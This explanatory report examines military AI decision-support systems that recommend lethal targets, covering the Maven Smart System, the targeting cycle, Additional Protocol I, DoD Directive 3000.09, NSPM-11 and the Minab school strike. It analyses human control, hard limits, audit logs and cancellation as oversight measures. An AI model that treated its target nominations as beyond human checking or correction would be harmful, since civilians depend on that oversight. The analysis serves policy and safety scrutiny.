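# Safeguards for machines that recommend lethal force: explanation, hard limits, audit and cancellation

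## What it means for a machine to recommend lethal force

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces have used such software for decades, at first for simple tasks such as calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems rely on machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some of them produce nominations, which are recommendations that commanders consider a particular person or object for attack. In a false nomination, the person or object is not a lawful target.

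"Lawful" here means lawful under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Its principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to verify targets, minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

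### From the commander's aim to the attack

Most of targeting is office work. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and staffs go back through them. The American cycle for planned air strikes takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day on which aircraft fly the missions, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

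The cycle starts with an aim, such as stopping missile launches from a certain region, and staff officers spend roughly the first 12 hours turning it into guidance. Software does little of this work so far. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI help with higher-level intent more an aspiration than a practice, although AI-assisted wargames may influence the goals indirectly.

Nomination comes next and takes about 24 hours in the air cycle. Analysts look for people, vehicles and buildings whose loss would serve the aim, and planners rank them on a list. Software plays a large part at this stage. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, label vehicles in drone video. Other systems flag people because data about their habits correlate with data about existing suspects.

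During the review that follows, legal advisers check whether each entry is a lawful target, analysts estimate collateral damage (incidental harm to nearby civilians and civilian property), and planners match weapons to targets. Blanchard and Bruun note that some commentators expect AI to improve these estimates, for example by mapping critical infrastructure. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps users choose a munition. A reviewer who works from the file assembled by the nominating software can easily repeat the software's errors unless they check a source that the software did not filter.

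A commander with the necessary authority then accepts the nomination, rejects it or sends it back. Software carries the request up the chain of command. In the American system that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, it also sends the target data and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved. Software may track the target's position while crews carry out the attack. Analysts then assess the damage with software's help, and their findings inform the next target list.

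Unplanned targets go through dynamic targeting, which takes less than 72 hours. Air planners hold a small number of aircraft in reserve for it. The duty to take precautions applies to both planned and unplanned targets, though reviewers have far less time for unplanned ones.

### Informing, recommending and engaging

Software can play three roles in an attack. It informs when it labels a truck on a video feed or counts the trucks in a depot. It recommends when it proposes a truck for attack or ranks one truck above another. It selects and engages when, once activated, it picks out and attacks a truck without further human intervention. A weapon that does this is an autonomous weapon system.

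Blanchard and Bruun see an important difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems in how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks that civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. People therefore set an autonomous weapon's target types, duration of use and geographical range beforehand, and give the operator a way to shut it down. With decision support, preventing harm depends largely on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

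A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. One machine can allow either arrangement. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from such cases that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system belongs to.

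A human in the loop is a real safeguard, but the human acts late in the process. By then, software may have filtered the feeds, discarded most of the objects in them and ranked the rest. The approving officer judges this shortlist and may never see what the software left out. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, also affects how the officer judges the shortlist.

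*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars that draws partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Computer vision from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI to its forces, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. On this account, a human commander decided to attack, but he probably would not have faced that decision without the detection.

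The Syrian case also complicates the useful distinction that Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) draw in *Stop Saying "AI"* between systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets. Both can make the same mistake with the same severity, but nomination worries them more because it lets people hand over the morally weighty choice of who might die. As far as the published account goes, the software in the Syrian case only detected a vehicle, but in the middle of a raid that detection worked much like a nomination. The time and information a person has when the output arrives seem to matter at least as much as what the function is officially called.

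Scholars disagree about the line between decision support and autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun keep both terms but would tie them to particular uses. Wood and colleagues want the debate to drop "AI" as a category as far as possible and judge each type of system separately. They argue that a weapon with narrow autonomy in the final stage of an attack mainly raises questions of reliability, while decision support affects human judgement itself. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine Israel's reported use of decision-support systems, including Lavender, which ranks people for possible attack. They argue that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distrust the word "support" because it assumes a benefit that still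 has to be shown.

There is still an argument for distinguishing machines that recommend lethal force from fully autonomous weapons. A person who can refuse is a safeguard that a fully autonomous weapon lacks, and rules such as DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, need some boundary. Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether the approving person has the time, information and authority to say no. The answer may well differ between headquarters, even when they run the same software.

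### The Maven Smart System

The main current example is Project Maven, an American program that began in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main builder of the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what a user sees. The system brings many data sources onto one map; the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 of them in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects one, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the effects on the same interface. An algorithm can propose and rank the options, but human analysts remain responsible for validating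 the labels.

Large language models, which interpret and generate text, let users question the data in ordinary language and search for patterns across thousands of detections. The distinction between recommending a target and engaging it has mattered in contracts for these models. According to CSIS, Anthropic's model Claude has powered these functions, and in 2026 the company refused Pentagon terms that would have removed its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court.

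Admirers of the system usually cite a comparison from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps had refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which range from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Later accounts date the result differently, with CSIS placing it in the exercises of 2023–24 and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco in 2022.

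The comparison covers staff and output in training. It does not measure how many nominations were correct, and practice targets are a poor guide to error rates in a city full of civilians. Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

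Use of the Maven Smart System has since grown far beyond exercises. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Another official credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). These figures come from officials who favour the system, and they measure only activity.

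### The military case and the concern

One argument for such systems is that analysts have too much data to review. CSIS cites an executive of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Another argument is speed. Under the 72-hour air cycle, a commander who suddenly wants a couple of dozen known targets struck may wait three or four days.

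There is also a humanitarian argument for these machines, because people make terrible targeting mistakes without any machine learning. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync between headquarters, and that using the wrong version can lead to civilian casualties or friendly fire. A single up-to-date database would remove some of that risk, and analysts could use the time they save to check each target more carefully. Nothing in the software makes them do so, however, and an ambition of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that commanders would use much of that time for more targets.

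Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that the speed and scale of attacks using these systems can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. It holds that an armed force cannot excuse a missing precaution by citing time pressure it created itself. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promise of greater accuracy with reports from Gaza suggesting that decision support can make unlawful harm worse in some circumstances. The American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows what is at stake. It killed at least 157 people, according to Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

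Hard evidence on civilian outcomes is scarce. Maven's computer vision reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017, and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no sign that it reduced harm there. According to Bot Mutiny's digest of that article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Recorded deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to about 0.5.

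Those numbers cannot show that the software caused the rise, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before, and the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven. The numbers are still some evidence against the claim that better detection alone improves protection.

### Explainable, limited, auditable, cancellable

If detection alone does not protect civilians, their protection depends largely on the rest of the system. Four properties of the whole system, including its software and people, affect whether human control is more than a formality.

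A system is explainable if the person who must decide can learn, in the time available, which data and steps led to a nomination. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. An explanation that is merely plausible could reassure a reviewer about a false nomination.

A system is limited if hard limits restrict what it may recommend or do. A hard limit is a restriction that a separate mechanism enforces and that the recommending model cannot override. One example is a filter that blocks every nomination matching a no-strike list, the register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. A written instruction to avoid hospitals is not a hard limit, because it works only if the model follows it.

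A system is auditable if an investigator who was not present can reconstruct a decision. This requires an audit log, a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, human actions and results.

A system is cancellable if someone can still stop an action after it has begun. Every attack has a last cancellation point, after which people can no longer stop or divert it. This point depends on the weapon. A crew can turn an aircraft back, but nobody can stop an ordinary artillery shell once it leaves the barrel. A decision can be reversible only before the weapon takes effect. For example, a commander can withdraw a nomination or revoke an approval. People cannot undo a death after the strike, though they can treat the wounded, compensate families and correct the target list.

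## What law and policy require of these systems

The duty to stop an attack that has gone wrong comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The diplomats who drafted it had commanders, pilots and gunners in mind, and none of its articles mentions software. Anyone who builds a decision-support system therefore has to start with what the law requires of people in a headquarters and work out what the software must give them. National policies deal with machines more directly, but most of their detailed requirements apply to weapons, not to software that only recommends.

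### Article 57: verify, take precautions, cancel

Article 57, the rule of precautions in attack, applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, so a commander cannot meet its requirements by pointing to a confidence score. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. They must warn civilians in advance when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

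Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Under Articles 50 and 52, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship is a civilian building.

These articles do not prescribe a user interface, but they imply several requirements for one:

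- A reviewer can open the evidence behind a nomination, see how old it is and where it came from, and check it against a source that the software did not filter.
- The output shows doubt. A reviewer who sees only the label "hostile vehicle" cannot tell when the presumption of civilian status applies.
- The system compares every nomination with the no-strike list, and does so again when the list or the target's location changes.
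- When several targets would serve the same aim, planners see the expected civilian harm for each. A list ranked only by time to strike hides the comparison that Article 57 requires.
- Someone keeps watching the target after approval, and new information reaches a person who can still stop the attack.

Whether Article 57 requires attackers to keep watching a target after approving it depends on how one reads the article. The duty to cancel begins when a problem "becomes apparent", so a lawyer could argue that if nobody looks at the target again, no problem becomes apparent and the attackers have no duty to stop. But the article opens with a general duty of constant care to spare civilians, which is hard to reconcile with a system designed so that nobody looks.

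The word "feasible" gives commanders considerable latitude. Britain and several other parties have declared that it means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. But better tools make more checks practicable. A commander whose system can compare a building with the no-strike list in a second can hardly call that comparison infeasible. Human Rights Watch's argument about self-inflicted time pressure also supports treating more checks as feasible.

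Article 57 sets no minimum time or number of sources for checking a target, and a commander who attacks the wrong building after a reasonable check has not necessarily broken the law. To judge afterwards whether the check was reasonable, investigators need to know what the commander saw and could have seen. The article does not mention an audit log, but without one investigators may be unable to find this out.

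The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified the protocol. Most of Article 57 nevertheless counts as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. The United States also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

### Article 36: does decision support need a weapons review?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of its own policy.

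Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system needs a weapons review. Those who think it doesn't can point out that a map with yellow boxes does not itself injure anyone. If everything that helps a commander choose a target were a means of warfare, states would have to review binoculars, weather satellites and spreadsheets. They can also argue that a weapons review suits such software badly. Reviewers can ask whether a rule prohibits a type of mine, but whether a target nomination is right can change from day to day, and Article 57 already governs each attack.

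Supporters of a review reply that "means or method" must cover more than "weapon" does. "Method" probably supports their case better than "means". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), guardian of the Geneva Conventions, advises in its 2006 guide that reviewers examine a weapon together with the way forces will use it. A headquarters that does its targeting with a small fraction of the staff it once needed is fighting differently, and one could sensibly call that a new method of warfare even if the headquarters has bought only software. A review before purchase also has a practical benefit, because that is when a state has most leverage over a supplier to demand measured error rates, logs and a way to withdraw a nomination.

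The objection about binoculars shows that the duty to review needs a limit. A workable one might cover software that nominates or ranks people and objects for attack, and exempt software that only stores or displays data. This would still miss some software that should be reviewed, such as the vehicle detection used in the 2019 Baghdadi raid. States can adopt such a review as policy without first settling what Article 36 means, and they would have to repeat it whenever a new version of the model behaves differently.

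Under a US memorandum on counter-drone systems, the extent of review depends on whether a system is classed as a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memorandum, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, says lawyers should complete weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review.

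### DoD Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the most detailed public policy on autonomy in weapons. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It covers both autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, cue and prioritise targets by itself as long as the operator decides which to attack.

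Paragraph 1.2.a(2) requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This is the closest the directive comes to requiring the explainable and auditable system described in the previous section, but it is weaker because it covers technologies and data sources, not individual outputs. An engineer could meet the explainability requirement with a general briefing on how the model works, and the officer on duty would still not know why it flagged a particular house. The word "appropriate" also qualifies the whole list, making the requirements proportionate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Those consequences are grave for lethal force, so a strict reading is defensible.

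Under paragraph 1.2.a(1), testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input before it continues. The paragraph therefore specifies what happens when a weapon cannot keep within its limits, which many written safeguards do not. The requirement would carry over well to decision support, where each nomination could have an expiry time and a map boundary. If the nomination expired before the attack, or the target left the area, the system would withdraw the nomination or send it back to a person for fresh verification.

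The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. Deactivation differs from the cancellation that Article 57 requires. When staff switch off software that nominates targets, an aircraft may still be flying towards a target the software proposed an hour earlier. To comply with both rules, a headquarters needs one procedure for switching off the software and another for cancelling attacks already under way on targets it proposed.

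Paragraph 1.2.f incorporates five AI ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. An auditor could use these to find out how engineers built a model, but would need an additional log to find out what it recommended on a given night. "Governable" requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Detection is harder than deactivation, because a false nomination looks like any other until someone compares it with what was actually there. The principle therefore depends on analysts following up on strikes and feeding their findings back.

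Beyond these design clauses, the directive requires realistic testing, operator training and legal review. Many autonomous weapons also need senior review, in which two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they verify that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

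### What the directive leaves out

Under paragraph 1.1.b(7), the directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A stand-alone program that nominates targets and passes them to a person appears to fall under this exclusion. Paragraph 1.1.b(2) also excludes unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that supplies video to the program.

The exclusion leaves some room for argument because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's military dictionary, which counts a weapon together with the related equipment it needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could claim that software that sends fire orders to artillery is part of the artillery system, and the reply would be that the guns can fire without it.

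The excluded software matters in practice. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts") cites a Washington Post report that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

Software that recommends force must meet the design clauses if it counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. But it is exempt from senior review, the Pentagon's highest level of scrutiny, because paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts weapons without an autonomous mode. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and vessels against incoming materiel targets are also exempt. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons gives developers an incentive to keep a person pressing "approve", even if that person knows little about the target, because doing so avoids senior review.

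| Rule | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Stand-alone decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 precautions | Applies to its users | Applies to its users | Applies to its users |
| Legal review as a weapon | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Design clauses of Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Senior review | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| 2020 AI principles | Yes, through the directive | Yes, through the directive | Yes, through the 2020 memorandum |

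The directive's definition of "unintended engagements" leaves a subtler gap. The directive aims to reduce failures that could lead to such engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose a system mistakes a school for a barracks and recommends striking it, and the commander approves. The commander intended to hit that building but was wrong about what it was. On a literal reading, this is not an unintended engagement, although such mistakes are the typical way decision support kills civilians. "Intend" could be read more generously, as referring to the barracks the commander had in mind, but the definition would be better if it did not depend on that reading.

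### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces determine what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting says that in current systems a human in the loop initiates actions. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop, and adds that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

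The effect on safeguards depends on what "actions" means. If the action is an attack, the system is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and generally needs senior review. If the action is to redirect a sensor or send a nomination to an artillery unit, the directive may not apply. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That assurance describes present practice, so it doesn't contradict the chapter, which is about the future.

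The doctrine's drafters acknowledged that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but they did not provide them. They added material on reducing civilian harm, but outsiders cannot assess it because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

The second major document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June (CFR, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers all the AI these bodies adopt, including decision support. That AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Commanders at every level remain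 responsible for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and the law.

Applied to decision support, controllability would require a way to learn how nominations turned out and to act on that information, which many systems lack. The memorandum does not list explanation as a required quality, so a model that nobody can explain might satisfy it if the model performs reliably and staff can correct it.

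NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's usage restrictions is part of the background. An armed force therefore has to take responsibility for its own hard limits, since it can no longer count on a supplier to enforce them against the force's wishes.

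NSPM-11 rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its associated guidance. The framework issued with Biden's memorandum barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel responsible for the estimates. It was one of the few American rules that specifically addressed a decision-support function. NSPM-11 calls for a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so a similar rule may exist but be classified.

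The same 90-day deadline, which expired on 3 September, applied to an updated Directive 3000.09. No updated text had become public by early December 2026. The Washington Post found none by the end of September, according to RTVI, and reported that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive. On 30 November, the officials setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command circulated a list of deadlines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the list in detail, covering robotics careers, consultations with Congress and the choice of a commander, but mentions no new directive. The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available statement of the policy.

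There are many suggestions for the rewrite. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress may also act. A Senate panel had approved its own rules by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

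The 2020 AI principles also appear to remain in effect. Directive 3000.09 incorporates them, and there is no public record of the Pentagon withdrawing them. They now compete with other priorities, since a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force. A review published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, suggests that their practical influence is modest. The review covered six responsible-AI tenets from 2021, which grew out of the earlier principles. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stresses that the tenets come from a memo, which lacks the force of a department instruction.

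The GAO surveyed one official from each of 10 projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether their system would get the continuous monitoring after deployment that a governable system needs. The office that helps teach the guidelines to project teams had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the officials were describing their own work, so they had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

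### NATO, Britain, the ICRC and the United Nations

NATO and Britain draw the boundary differently from Directive 3000.09. NATO's principles of responsible use include explainability, traceability and governability. The allies adopted them in 2021 and kept them when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. The principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover a recommending system whether or not it is classed as a weapon. NATO has a direct interest because it bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI in November 2024 that also covers AI across defence, and its 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons. The coverage is broad, but the principles are general, and neither NATO's list nor Britain's phrase is as concrete as the American clause on limits of time and area.

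The ICRC urges states to adopt binding law that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* sets out the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which closely matches the Pentagon's. Software that recommends an engagement but leaves the decision to an operator therefore falls outside the ICRC's definition.

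A case in the same article shows how hard the boundary can be to draw. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported that operators had directed the drone to the station and that its onboard software then picked the specific target, apparently the propane tanks. One could describe this as human selection with automated homing or as an autonomous attack within a small area.

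The United Nations talks, like the ICRC, focus on weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision. In September 2026 a group of government experts worked on a draft that would have required a human to verify AI-selected targets before a strike, the provision most relevant to decision support. According to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, American and Russian diplomats had this provision removed on the last day of the session. They also secured the deletion of requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably. The Post relied on unnamed participants in a closed meeting, and neither government replied to its questions.

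The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Its members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Even a strong treaty in 2028 would probably not cover decision support. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked for states' views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, but this request set no rules.

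### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" or "meaningful human control"

Many of these disagreements come from a choice between two standards. Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments and most campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, brought that phrase into the debate in 2013.

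American officials have defended their wording at the UN by arguing that the right degree of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, and a crew that insisted on approving each shot might die. In the officials' view, what matters is that the weapon carries out the commander's intention, which hands-on control does not guarantee. A gunner with a manual sight has plenty of control but may still hit the wrong house, which a guided munition could spare. People can exercise judgement in advance, when they decide where, when and against what to use a weapon.

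Advocates of meaningful human control answer that "appropriate" sets no minimum. The organisation that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate, and it can allow that judgement to be made weeks before the attack, when nobody knows who will be near the target. For these advocates, control requires a person who understands the situation at the time, can predict roughly what the weapon will do and can intervene. Their critics object that "meaningful" is just as open to interpretation. It is, but a standard tied to the moment of attack at least rules out some arrangements.

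Both camps had weapons in mind, and decision support changes the argument somewhat. An officer who can reject every nomination formally has complete control, even if they approve each one after a glance. Judgement is the more demanding standard here, because it depends on whether the officer weighed anything before approving. However, the directive applies that standard only to weapon systems. Advocates of control can reasonably reply that an officer with no time to open the evidence has no meaningful control either. At the pace of decisions that US Army leaders hope for, the two standards might well lead to the same verdict, provided that somebody recorded what the officer looked at.

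## How a recommendation is produced and how wrong it can be

To weigh a nomination properly, an officer needs to know how often similar nominations are false. That rate depends on the sensors, model and records used to produce them. It also depends, more than most people expect, on how rare lawful targets are among the objects the system examines.

### From raw data to a ranked list

A recommendation starts with data from drones and satellites that take pictures, receivers that pick up radio and telephone signals, and analysts who write reports. This data contains errors before any model processes it. In the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel notes that early in the Iraq war American forces often located targets with coordinates accurate only to within 100 metres. An error of that size can be the distance between a military target and a school. The school in Minab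 that American missiles hit in February 2026 stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Sensors also miss things, and a camera that cannot see through a roof provides no evidence that the building is empty.

A model then labels or scores what the sensors collected. A computer-vision model compares an image with patterns learned from labelled examples and returns a label with a score, such as "military truck, 0.82". If the people who labelled the examples mistook water tankers for fuel trucks, the model learns the same mistake, and a test that uses the same labels marks the wrong answer as correct.

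Scoring people is harder, because no sensor measures whether someone is a combatant. Models rely instead on proxies, measurable traits that tend to accompany hostile status. According to press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, summarised by Wood and colleagues, Lavender combines phone and messaging metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score. But a family fleeing bombardment also moves often. The ICRC report describes an American system, SKYNET, that gave a well-known journalist a higher probability of belonging to al-Qaeda than many actual members, because of his location and phone use. Feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a score, may expose such a proxy, but someone still has to judge whether the proxy is a good indicator of hostile status.

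Fusion combines the sources into one assessment. A system might mark a vehicle as hostile because it drives unusually, comes from a certain area and appears shortly after an enemy attack. A civilian escaping the fighting could easily meet all three conditions. Fusion helps most when the sources fail for different reasons. Otherwise it can add up their errors while showing the user only a single label.

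Finally, the system nominates each object that scores above a threshold and ranks the nominations. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch the result as a ranked target list in which each entry has a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate. Readers of the list need to know what the ranking measures. If it measures military importance, a clinic misidentified as a headquarters will rank above a correctly identified truck.

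Errors carry forward because each step usually uses the previous step's output as if it were correct. If five steps are each right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches them.

### How an old record became a target

The Minab strike shows how an error can pass through the whole process without any model misreading an image. American records classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following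 years, but nobody updated its entry in the database.

Staff then fed the uncorrected entry into the Maven Smart System, and the site became a recommended target for the first day of the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that Maven did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken staff hours. Some personnel at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

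Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, and they appear to be right about where the error originated. But staff who believe the software checks the records have less reason to check them themselves, so the software can contribute to a strike even if it works as its contract specifies.

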